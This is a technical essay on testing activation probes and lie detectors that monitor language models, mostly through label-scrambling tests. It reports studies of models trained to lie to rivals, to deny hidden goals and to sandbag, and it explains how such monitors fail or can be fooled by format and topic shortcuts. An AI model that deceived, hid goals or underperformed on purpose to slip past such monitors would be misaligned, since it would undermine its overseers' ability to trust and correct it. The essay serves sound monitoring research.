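A request from an analyst who wants to take malware apart uses much the same vocabulary as one from a criminal who wants to spread it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can separate such requests.

Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means probe to each of five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz then used another 200 requests from the same two datasets to choose the layer and to set the threshold at the score that 95% of the harmful ones exceeded. The first test used 320 more AdvBench requests and 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't.

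The second test used 70 matched pairs. A language model drafted them, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand. The two members of a pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. The probes and thresholds were unchanged.

| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught (matched) | Harmless requests blocked (matched) |
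|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

On XSTest, the same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of harmless requests. A developer who tested only on the broad data would have expected almost no false alarms.

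Label scrambling would not have revealed the fault. With 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests, AUROCs under scrambled labels have a standard deviation of about 0.024, so the broad scores are about 20 standard deviations above 0.5. The probes would also pass on the matched pairs, where the standard deviation is about 0.05 and even Llama's 0.701 is four standard deviations above chance. Swapping labels within pairs wouldn't have revealed the fault either. On Llama, the harmful request outscored its partner in 58 of 70 pairs, compared with about 35 expected by chance. The probe does respond to something about harm, but it also blocks 69 of 70 legitimate requests.

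Suppose, as an invented example, that a probe's total score is a topic score plus 1 point if the request is harmful. The topic score is the same for both requests in a pair, one harmful and one harmless, and is normally distributed across topics with a standard deviation of 2. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but across all these requests the AUROC is only 0.64, and a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful ones blocks 87% of the harmless ones. If harmless requests about cooking and travel score 20 points lower, the probe separates the harmful requests from them almost perfectly.

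Schwarz ran a different shuffle that bears on this explanation, keeping every label and score the same but pairing each harmful request with a new harmless one from the same category. There were ten categories of seven pairs each. The table shows how often the harmful request scored higher than its partner.

| Model | True partners | Shuffled partners | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 71.2% | 0.0004 |
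| Mistral 7B | 88.6% | 75.7% | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.9% | 85.5% | 0.0031 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.9% | 82.5% | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.9% | 88.0% | 0.0504 |

Most of the ranking accuracy above chance remains when each harmful request is compared with any harmless request from the same category instead of its specific partner. For Llama, 21 of the 33 percentage points above chance remain, and for Qwen 2.5 32B, 38 of 43 remain. Recognising the category can't explain this, because each category has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The remaining accuracy must come from something that distinguishes the two kinds of request across a whole category, perhaps the vocabulary typical of harmful instructions, or perhaps harm itself.

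The other 5 to 13 points appear only when requests are paired with their true partners. A topic component in the score would produce this pattern, because it cancels when both requests share a topic and distorts the comparison when they don't. In the invented example, shuffling partners would lower the figure from 100% to 64%. Schwarz draws no conclusion about the cause, and partners also resemble each other in form, so the topic explanation is plausible but not established.

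A text baseline would have shown, before anyone wrote a matched pair, that wording alone was enough to score close to the probes on the broad data. Schwarz trained two simple classifiers on the same 200 requests, one using words and the other using short strings of characters. Their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data but fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. The probes scored considerably higher on the matched pairs, which suggests they weren't relying only on wording.

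Restricted scrambling, which shuffles labels only within each source, would not have changed any labels in the training data, because every harmful request came from AdvBench and every harmless one from Alpaca.

Even when Schwarz chose the threshold using other matched pairs, the average of the probes' miss rate and false-block rate was still 23–33%. Three other types of classifier, trained on the same broad data, made the opposite mistake. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Schwarz uses the name "Entanglement Wall" for the combination of near-perfect ranking on broad data, a large drop on matched pairs and errors that remain with a new threshold. Three of the five original probes met all of Schwarz's preset criteria, and two gave mixed results.

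The name "wall" is slightly misleading, since the activations did contain the distinction. On the three models tested, classifiers trained on matched labels had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. When trained on these 70 pairs and applied to two other sets of 120 and 217, they still scored 0.930 to 0.982. But text-only classifiers trained on the same matched labels reached 0.908 to 0.955, and adding the activations did not measurably improve them. The drafted pairs evidently still contained verbal cues. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but found a similar form of request in only 72% of its comparisons.

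Broader training data may be a more practical remedy than matched pairs. Schwarz also fitted probes to about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, correcting for how activations normally vary. With thresholds set on other requests from that collection, one version caught 94–97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 16–26% of the harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is far lower than 69–99%, but probably still too high for automatic blocking. The data, the type of probe and the prompt format all changed at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

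### Format in place of situation

Noël's word counts show that format can separate test prompts from user requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) showed that probes use format.

The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with messages from real users. The benchmark questions are tests, but they also follow rigid templates, often with options A to D. Devbunova separated the two properties with a 2×2 design, adding tests that look like conversation and user requests that look like benchmark questions. The conversational tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning, and a language model produced the benchmark-style requests by rewriting real ones. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

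| Prompts | Intended answer | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looks nearly perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained to separate, but its balanced accuracy is 51% when all four rows have equal weight.

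Several controls suggest that the template itself is responsible. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user requests, which had differed by a factor of about two. Almost none of the user requests were classified as evaluation when they were rewritten in formal academic prose without the template. Some benchmark-style rewrites contained answers that the rewriting model had added by accident. Removing these answers raised the error from 55–70% to about 94%, so they had made the effect look smaller than it was.

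The probe would have passed a label-shuffling test on the standard training data by a wide margin. Scrambling labels within each format would have been impossible, because every benchmark-style prompt was a test and every free-form prompt was a user request. Only new data, in which the format did not match the situation, exposed the problem.

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds of prompt had learned the evaluation context. I'm

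 less sure, because both kinds of deployment prompt began as messages in the same collection of user chats, ShareGPT, and neither kind of test prompt did. A probe that recognised text from that collection would do just as well in the last column. The held-out prompts came from the same four sources, so they can't settle the matter. A fifth source would help, such as conversational tests that somebody else had written.

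A probe's direction also depends on the wording that defines "a test". Noël wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of wording, some announcing an evaluation and some announcing ordinary use, and built a probe direction from each. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, while directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between model size and measured awareness ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, so a researcher could have reported either trend in good faith.

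One form of label scrambling did raise doubts about these probes. Noël scrambled the labels used to build a published direction but scored the result against the true test labels. The published score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Across eight cases (four models, each with two prompt formats), the average score of the scrambled directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the scrambled average in only three cases.

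This works because the true test labels still correlate with format, so a meaningless direction can score well if it happens to track format. Random directions scored well compared with the deception probe of Asad and colleagues for a similar reason. Shuffling the test labels too would have removed that correlation and made the published scores look much better.

### Instruction in place of lying

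In the benchmark data, format and situation coincided because of how people collect prompts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which two labels coincide by design. A prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
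| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an analyst trains a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so the probe could just as well be detecting the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

No shuffle of those data can separate the two readings. Write yᵢ for the true bit in example i and zᵢ for the prescribed answer. If yᵢ = zᵢ for every i, then for any reordering π,

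y_π(i) = z_π(i)

Each scramble of the truth labels is therefore also a scramble of the prescribed answers, so both sets of labels give the same refitted probe, null distribution and p-value. The same is true of restricted shuffles, because they also only reorder the labels.

The two readings come apart only with rivals, where one label is the reverse of the other. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so for a probe trained on allies

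AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. Someone who assumed that the first probe detected truth might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide it.

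Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, with a system prompt telling it to deceive rivals, two probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly. Both would have passed a shuffle test on the ally data, but on rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

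The game is much simpler than real deception. Its prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, and a developer may not have caught it lying yet.

Deception probes trained on contrasting instructions have a related problem. Their label is "the model was told to deceive", which may or may not match "the model lied". If the model lies at rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and the two are equally common, the labels agree at a rate of

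½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

Suppose a model is told to be honest in half the cases and to deceive in the other half. If it always obeys, the instruction matches its behavior in every case, which is perfect aliasing. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to deceive, the two match in 87.5% of cases. In the Goldowsky-Dill training data, the same sentence appears with both instructions, so the label records only the instruction.

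Natarajan and colleagues argue that such probes detect an intention to deceive. They trained 2,000 of them on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In their interpretation, changing the instruction changes the intention, while changing the facts changes only the content. But AUROC would also depend mostly on the instruction if the probes had learned its wording or the role it assigns, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

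In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the standard probe may have detected something other than deception. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, even by leaving things out. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers when the role calls for a lie. It also flagged a good deal of harmless fiction.

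Hollinsworth and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using two models fine-tuned to pursue different hidden goals and to deny having them. When both models denied having a particular goal, one was lying and the other was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, so no classifier reading the text could have told the two denials apart, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

A probe that only recognised which model was running could, in principle, do the same. A second comparison, within each model, guards against that. Each model denied either the goal it had or goals it didn't have, and the probe told these denials apart with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models. The wording does differ here, since each question names a different goal. A confound would have to explain both results, so a simple one is less likely.

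### Good scores that don't transfer

Often the clearest sign of a confound is that a probe's score collapses on a dataset from another source. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on the Goldowsky-Dill role-playing responses ranked deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) backwards, with AUROCs of only 0.157 to 0.273. Average held-out AUROCs within a single dataset were 0.88 to 0.91 on the same models.

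With 420 deceptive and 512 honest sandbagging responses, an AUROC of 0.157 is about 18 standard deviations below chance. The probe's score is strongly related to the label, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign would give 0.843, but an analyst needs labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign needs reversing. One possible cause is the difference in format, because the role-playing responses are free text and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging itself had AUROCs of at least 0.99 even on the smallest model, which also suggests a shortcut. A text baseline on each dataset would be an easy way to look for one.

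The reversal doesn't always occur. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a role-playing probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. The 0.157 came from the same model, but at an earlier layer and with a probe fitted differently. Restricting the probe to directions chosen for their apparent meaning raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662, and the best set of directions found by a greedy search reached 0.832. The activations therefore contained useful information that the training data didn't lead the probe to use.

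Natarajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the variety of deception. Across ten datasets, the standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement raised it only to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from a set targeting 16 kinds of deception, raised it to 0.797. On sandbagging, a pair about concealment improved the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657.

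The figure of 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because each winner was chosen by its score on the test data. When winners were chosen on one half of a dataset and tested on the other, the same pair came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the matching is partly real. Probes trained directly on each dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These probes would easily pass a scrambling test, even though much of their score may come from quirks of the dataset.

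Fine-tuned detectors can have the same problem as activation probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer the question "did you lie?" about their own transcripts. Training on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Combining more datasets didn't help.

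The detectors transferred to lies that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models denying that they could produce ASCII art also worked on models pretending to be bad at chess, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Holding out whole types of lie revealed this failure, whereas shuffling the labels within the training types would have shown only that the score of 0.95 wasn't due to chance.

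Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, which attribute the failures only partly to the detectors. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so it can't report it. Some "lies" may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a confident user. Playing a role may change what the model takes to be true, in which case the label is wrong. About a quarter of the study's labels changed when a second model reviewed them. Shuffling the labels can't reveal a systematic labelling error, because a detector can learn the error as easily as the truth.

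Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with new data. They trained on 28 families of falsehoods, with equal numbers of true and false examples and controls for length and number of messages. They estimated that only 0.74% of the labels were wrong, partly because they mostly used cases where the transcript itself contradicts the statement. Sabotage detection kept improving up to the full training set, whereas more variety hadn't helped Hopkins and colleagues. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but cleaner labels and balanced data are reasonable guesses.

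Their weakest result was an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to hide that it underperforms at mathematics. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this suggests that, without the example, the model didn't believe it had the goal. If so, the low score is due more to a doubtful label than to a bad probe.

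## How should a scrambling test be run on a monitor?

The claim comes first, because it determines which shuffle to use and how much of the analysis to repeat.

1. Write the claim in a form that data could contradict. "The probe detects harmful intent" is too vague. "The activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic" is specific enough.
2. Choose the shuffle that breaks this relation and leaves everything else intact. For the claim above, that means shuffling labels within topics.
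3. Decide what counts as one independent example. If ten prompts come from one conversation, they share one shuffled label and stay on the same side of the training-test split.
4. Shuffle before the first step that uses the labels, then rerun that step and every later one.
5. Score each scrambled run on held-out examples, using the same measure as for the real run.
6. Publish the real score, the centre and spread of the scrambled scores, and the p-value together.

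Step 1 is easy to neglect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways that interpretability results go wrong, one of which is a mismatch between claim and measurement. Its example is a researcher who shows that a concept can be decoded and then reports that the network computes it.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *Decoding FGFR inhibitor sensitivity in cholangiocarcinoma with interpretable machine learning*. They used gene activity to predict how strongly 476 cancer cell lines respond to a family of drugs. They treated the cell line as the independent unit, shuffled the drug responses among cell lines 5,000 times, and refitted the whole pipeline each time, including data rescaling and model tuning. They scored every cell line with a model that hadn't seen it.

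The p-value should be reported with an effect size because it doesn't show how strong the relationship is. In one study, predicted and actual responses had a rank correlation of 0.36 across 476 pairs. If the pairs were unrelated, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.046, so 0.36 is nearly eight standard deviations above zero. Yet it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks.

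The shuffle was not restricted to cell lines from the same tissue. Because drug response differed between tissues, a model that detected only which tissue a cell line came from could also pass the test.

The centre of the null distribution is also worth reporting, because it isn't always 0.5, even with sound data. Suppose there are 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and each is tested with a probe fitted to the other 99. Leaving out a harmful prompt leaves 49 harmful ones, so a probe that has learned only the base rate gives it a score of 0.495. A harmless prompt gets 0.505. Every harmless prompt then outranks every harmful one, so the AUROC is 0. Scrambled runs are biased in the same way, which makes them a safer baseline for the real score than 0.5.

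### Choosing a layer inside the loop

When a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, and there are no ties, the held-out AUROC has a standard deviation of

σ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)]

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 50 of each, σ is 0.058. A single useless probe will score above 0.60 about 5% of the time.

Now suppose the analyst fits a probe at each of 30 layers and reports the best test score. If the layers were independent and all useless, at least one would exceed 0.60 in 79% of such studies. The highest of 30 normally distributed values lies, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would average

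0.5 + 2.04 × 0.058 ≈ 0.62

If the analyst chose the best probe from 30 layers, each scrambled run has to repeat that search. Chemists used the same remedy when they searched through descriptors. The analyst shuffles the labels once, refits the probe at all 30 layers with those labels, and keeps only the highest AUROC. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a null distribution of maxima. The analyst then counts how many maxima equal or exceed the best real score and uses that count in the usual p-value formula.

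The maximum-statistic correction compares the best layer's score with the highest score across all layers in each scrambled run. Suppose a probe's best layer scores 0.64. Comparing that score with the same layer's scrambled scores gives a p-value of about 0.008, while comparing it with the maxima gives 0.21 if the layers are independent.

The layers of a real model aren't independent. The table shows an extreme case in which the 30 layers form six groups of five, and the layers in each group give identical scores.

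| | 30 independent layers | Six groups of five identical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average best AUROC under scrambling | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Best AUROC needed to pass at 5% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| p-value for a best score of 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.047 |
| p-value after multiplying by 30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The crude correction in the last row treats both cases alike, whereas the maximum statistic adapts to the correlation between layers without the analyst having to estimate it. This works only if all 30 layers use the same shuffled labels within a run. If each layer gets its own shuffle, the layers' scores become independent, and the null distribution of the maximum is too high.

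Correcting with the maximum statistic also takes fewer shuffles. With 200 shuffles per layer, multiplying Jalal-Kamali's single-layer p-values by 20 gives at least about 0.10, however good the probe is. Reaching 0.05 that way would take 399 shuffles per layer. With the maximum statistic, 200 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 1/201, or about 0.005, for the whole search.

Analysts usually choose more than the layer. Trying three ways of averaging over tokens and four penalty strengths at each of 30 layers makes 360 combinations, and the best of 360 independent useless probes would score about 0.67 on average. The scrambling loop should therefore repeat the search over all of these choices. If some combinations have noisier scores than others, the analyst should first divide each score's distance from its null mean by its null standard deviation, or the noisiest combinations will dominate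 the maxima.

Correcting the p-value for the choice of layer still leaves the best layer's score inflated. If 30 independent layers would all score 0.60 on unlimited data, the highest test score among them will average about 0.72 on a test set of this size. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this inflation but leaves fewer examples for fitting and testing. The scrambled runs should then choose their layer using scrambled validation labels, and their test scores should average 0.5.

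Some choices that depend on the labels aren't in the code, so rerunning the code on scrambled labels won't repeat them. For example, a researcher might drop a dataset because its early results were disappointing. The only protection is a test set that nobody had looked at when the choice was made.

### Refit the probe or keep it fixed?

A developer should refit a new probe after every shuffle to test the whole pipeline, because part of the score may come from the fitting or the search.

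For a monitor already in use, shuffling the labels against the monitor's existing scores is enough. This tests only that monitor. It requires neither the training data nor the activations, so an outside auditor can run it on a monitor that a company won't share.

The fixed version is the Mann–Whitney rank test, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With three harmful and three harmless texts, there are 20 ways to place the three harmful labels in the ranking, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Only one puts the harmful texts in the top three places, so a perfect ranking has a p-value of 1/20. Standard software computes the test's p-value without shuffling. An analyst still needs shuffles if the labels have to move within topics or by whole conversation, but thousands of them take seconds.

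The test must use labels that were not used to develop the monitor. If developers used the labels to pick the layer or the training set, the fixed test will miss the resulting inflation, as it did for the antimalarial model. Reviewers should also label a random sample of traffic without seeing the scores. A reviewer who knows that the monitor flagged a text may be more likely to call it harmful, and that influence will count as evidence for the monitor in the shuffle test.

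A deployed monitor can pass a label-scrambling test and still miss most harmful texts. Suppose reviewers find 40 harmful texts in a sample of 440, and the monitor flagged five of them along with nine of the 400 harmless texts. If the labels were shuffled, between one and two of the 14 flagged texts would be labeled harmful on average, and five or more would be in only about one shuffle in 190. The p-value is therefore about 0.005, even though the monitor missed 35 of the 40 harmful texts.

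### When the labels get in before the shuffle

Shuffling the labels before the first step that uses them matters most when that step looks like routine data preparation. For example, an analyst might have 100 prompts, half of them labelled harmful, whose "activations" are 4,096 columns of noise. Before splitting the data, the analyst computes the difference between the average activations of the harmful and harmless prompts, then replaces each prompt's activations with its position along that direction.

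Every prompt helped to set the direction, so every prompt leans slightly towards its own class in each of the 4,096 columns. With d columns and n prompts, the gap between the classes is about

√(4d/n) = √(4 × 4,096 / 100) ≈ 12.8

standard deviations. A probe fitted to 70 of these prompts will separate the other 30 perfectly.

If the analyst now shuffles the labels and refits the probe on the prepared data, the scrambled AUROCs average about 0.5 and the probe passes. Swapping two lines of code may be enough to reverse this result. If the analyst shuffles the labels first and then recomputes the direction, the scrambled runs also reach an AUROC of 1.0, so p is 1 and the probe fails.

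In a similar case from cancer research, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched sequencing data from 33 types of cancer for microbial DNA (*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, *Nature*, 2020). They counted the reads (short stretches of sequenced DNA or RNA) that matched each microbe and trained classifiers on the counts. The classifiers distinguished one cancer from the others, and tumours from normal tissue, with high accuracy.

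The data came from eight sequencing centres, and the counts differed between centres for technical reasons. Poore and colleagues therefore normalised the counts before splitting the samples into training and test sets. They used a supervised method, which takes a list of technical variables whose influence to remove and a biological variable whose influence to preserve. The effect on the labels depends on the comparison.

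| What the classifier predicted | Variable the normalisation preserved | How the label could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour or normal tissue | Sample type, including tumour or normal | Directly |
| Which type of cancer | Sample type | Indirectly, through sequencing centre and hospital |
| Cancer patient or healthy, from blood plasma | Disease type | Directly |

They couldn't have preserved cancer type in the main dataset, because only one centre had sequenced some of the cancers.

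Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, re-examined the raw counts and found two errors. The first was that millions of human reads had been counted as bacterial. The second was in the normalised data. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp (Retraction Watch, *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024). Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 tumours of one adrenal cancer had exactly the same value for it, and almost all other samples had higher values. One of the original classifiers gave this virus more weight than any other microbe.

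As a blank control, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, then ran the original classification code on the corresponding normalised values. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published ones. Since the raw counts were all zero, the normalisation must have supplied the signal, though Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly which step went wrong.

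A simulation makes it plausible that the supervised method created the signal. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), a blog post with published code, generated 200 samples from four batches and gave them two fake disease labels unrelated to the microbes. Normalising to preserve the labels added no obvious signal when they were also unrelated to batch, but when one label was much more common in some batches, the normalised samples clustered by fake disease. According to an update to the post, however, the *Nature* study had preserved sample type in its main data, which is less likely to create differences between cancers.

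### What the scrambled controls could show

In 2020, Poore and colleagues described shuffling only age and sex, to decide whether to adjust for them. They reported scrambling disease labels in their reply to the critics, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). When they scrambled the labels or shuffled the counts, performance fell by similar amounts on raw and normalised data. They took this as strong evidence that the normalisation had not introduced a systematic bias.

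The drop in performance after shuffling is weak evidence that biology linked the labels to the counts. Sepich-Poore and colleagues started from the published table of normalised counts, so at least some of the shuffles presumably came after the normalisation. Shuffling the labels at that stage breaks their link to the counts whether biology or the normalisation created it, so performance falls either way. The noise example passed the same kind of test.

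Rerunning the normalisation after each shuffle would have helped detect the direct leaks, but not a leak of cancer type. The normalisation never used cancer type, so rerunning it with shuffled cancer types would have returned the same table. Any leak came through centre and hospital, and an unrestricted shuffle breaks their link to cancer type. The analyst would have to shuffle cancer types within each centre and hospital, so that a classifier relying on traces of the hospital would do as well on shuffled labels as on true ones. If a hospital contributed only one type of cancer, even this shuffle would leave its labels unchanged.

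Sepich-Poore and colleagues had a better argument. Within single sequencing centres, classifiers trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalised data and relied on similar microbes. This is evidence that normalisation wasn't the only source of the signal. But data from one centre can still differ by hospital or by part of the body, and the blog post identified both as possible explanations for clusters in such data. Sepich-Poore and colleagues conceded that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced information about cancer type, but they considered the effect minimal.

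Another of the original checks shows that splitting the data earlier isn't always enough. Poore and colleagues divided the raw counts into halves, normalised each half separately, and tested each half's classifiers on the other. Performance barely changed. But the normalisation still used each half's own sample types, centres and hospitals, so it could have left the same traces in both. For a monitor, this suggests that no preparation step should need the label of the example it is preparing, because that label won't be available in deployment.

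Shuffles can also differ in timing. In a global scramble, the analyst assigns false labels once, before any processing, and uses them throughout. In a dynamic scramble, the code draws new false labels each time it trains a model. Dynamic scrambling produces many null scores from one prepared dataset, but the preparation has already used the true labels. A global scramble can expose a direct leak in the preparation, but it yields only one null score, so the analyst has to repeat the entire analysis many times.

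*Pan-cancer analyses reveal cancer-type-specific fungal ecologies and bacteriome interactions* (Narunsky-Haziza, Sepich-Poore and colleagues, 2022), a related study of fungi in tumours, scrambled the labels in one control and shuffled the samples in another. Performance fell to chance in both, including on data corrected for batch effects. If the shuffles came before the correction, this result is evidence against a direct leak. If they came after it, performance would be expected to fall whether or not there was a leak. An unrestricted shuffle at either point would miss a leak through the sequencing centre. The study also classified cancers from raw counts within one centre, so it didn't depend on the correction alone.

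*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. By then, other papers had cited it 610 times. The notice, which Retraction Watch reprints, states that the problems undermine part of the paper's results, along with whatever the paper concluded from them. It doesn't say how much of the problem came from normalisation and how much from human reads. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a study of cancer prognosis built on the same data after an updated analysis failed to reproduce its results.

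A probe developer can easily run the equivalent of the empty table by replacing the stored activations with random numbers before any preparation, keeping the true labels, and running everything else as usual. If the score is well above the scrambled average, information about the labels is coming from the pipeline itself. In the noise example, this run would have scored 1.0.

### What the test costs

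The language model has to process each text only once. Storing activations averaged over each prompt's tokens takes about 250 megabytes for 1,000 prompts, 30 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per layer. Storing them for every token of 500-token prompts would take about 123 gigabytes. That may be necessary if the choice of tokens depends on the labels, because the scrambled runs then have to repeat the choice.

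The remaining computation is mostly refitting. Running 999 shuffles at 30 layers means 29,970 fits, which take 50 minutes on one processor at a tenth of a second each. Trying five penalties with five-fold cross-validation multiplies the work by 25, to about 21 hours, but a developer can spread it over many processors. Fine-tuned detectors need more compute because each scrambled run means training a language model again. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 scrambled runs. If even those take too much compute, the fixed test on new labels is the realistic option.

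| Scrambled runs | Smallest possible p-value | Likely range of the estimate if p is really 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.04 to 0.065 |

Ninety-nine shuffles are enough when the real score is far above all of the shuffled scores. A borderline result needs more, and the analyst should choose the number in advance, because adding shuffles until p drops below 0.05 is another form of selection.

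### Does almost any probe pass with enough data?

The answer is yes on a large test set, if the comparison is with a free shuffle. A useless probe would exceed these AUROCs 5% of the time.

| Independent test examples per class | One probe | Best of 30 independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

With 5,000 examples in each class, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.52 easily passes the test, even though it is practically useless. A probe that scores 0.95 on such a dataset would almost certainly pass the free shuffle, so running it adds little information, as was the case for the toxicity models.

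The objection is weaker than it looks, because many large datasets contain few independent examples of at least one class. Ten thousand prompts generated from 20 scenarios, ten harmful and ten harmless, may belong in the top row of the table. When the behaviour is rare, a developer may have millions of honest responses but only a dozen confirmed lies.

A restricted shuffle also remains a strict test however large the dataset is. The probe that read only topic had an AUROC of 0.80, and so did all of its within-topic shuffles. Collecting 100 times as many prompts with the same mix would change neither figure. With more data, however, a probe can pass by beating 0.80 very slightly, so the report has to give the distance from the null as well as the p-value.

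Large samples make the test better at finding mistakes in the pipeline. With 5,000 examples per class, 99 complete scrambled runs estimate the centre of the null distribution to within about 0.001. If the layer was chosen on separate data, that centre should be 0.500, so a centre of 0.510 would suggest a leak far too small to notice in a test set of 100.

### A reporting template

A report on a new probe can fit in a short table. The figures in this one are invented.

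| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic |
| Independent unit | Conversation; 50 harmful and 50 harmless in the test set |
| Shuffle | Whole conversations, within ten topics, before any data preparation |
| Rerun after each shuffle | Rescaling, choice of penalty, fitting, choice among 30 layers |
| Not rerun | Removal of one dataset by hand, before anyone saw the test set |
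| Real score | AUROC 0.84 at the best layer |
| Scrambled scores | 999 runs, best layer in each; mean 0.66, standard deviation 0.03, highest 0.77 |
| Effect size | 0.18 above the scrambled mean |
| p-value | 1/1,000 = 0.001 |
| Blank run | 0.61 with random numbers for activations; about 0.62 expected for the best of 30 |
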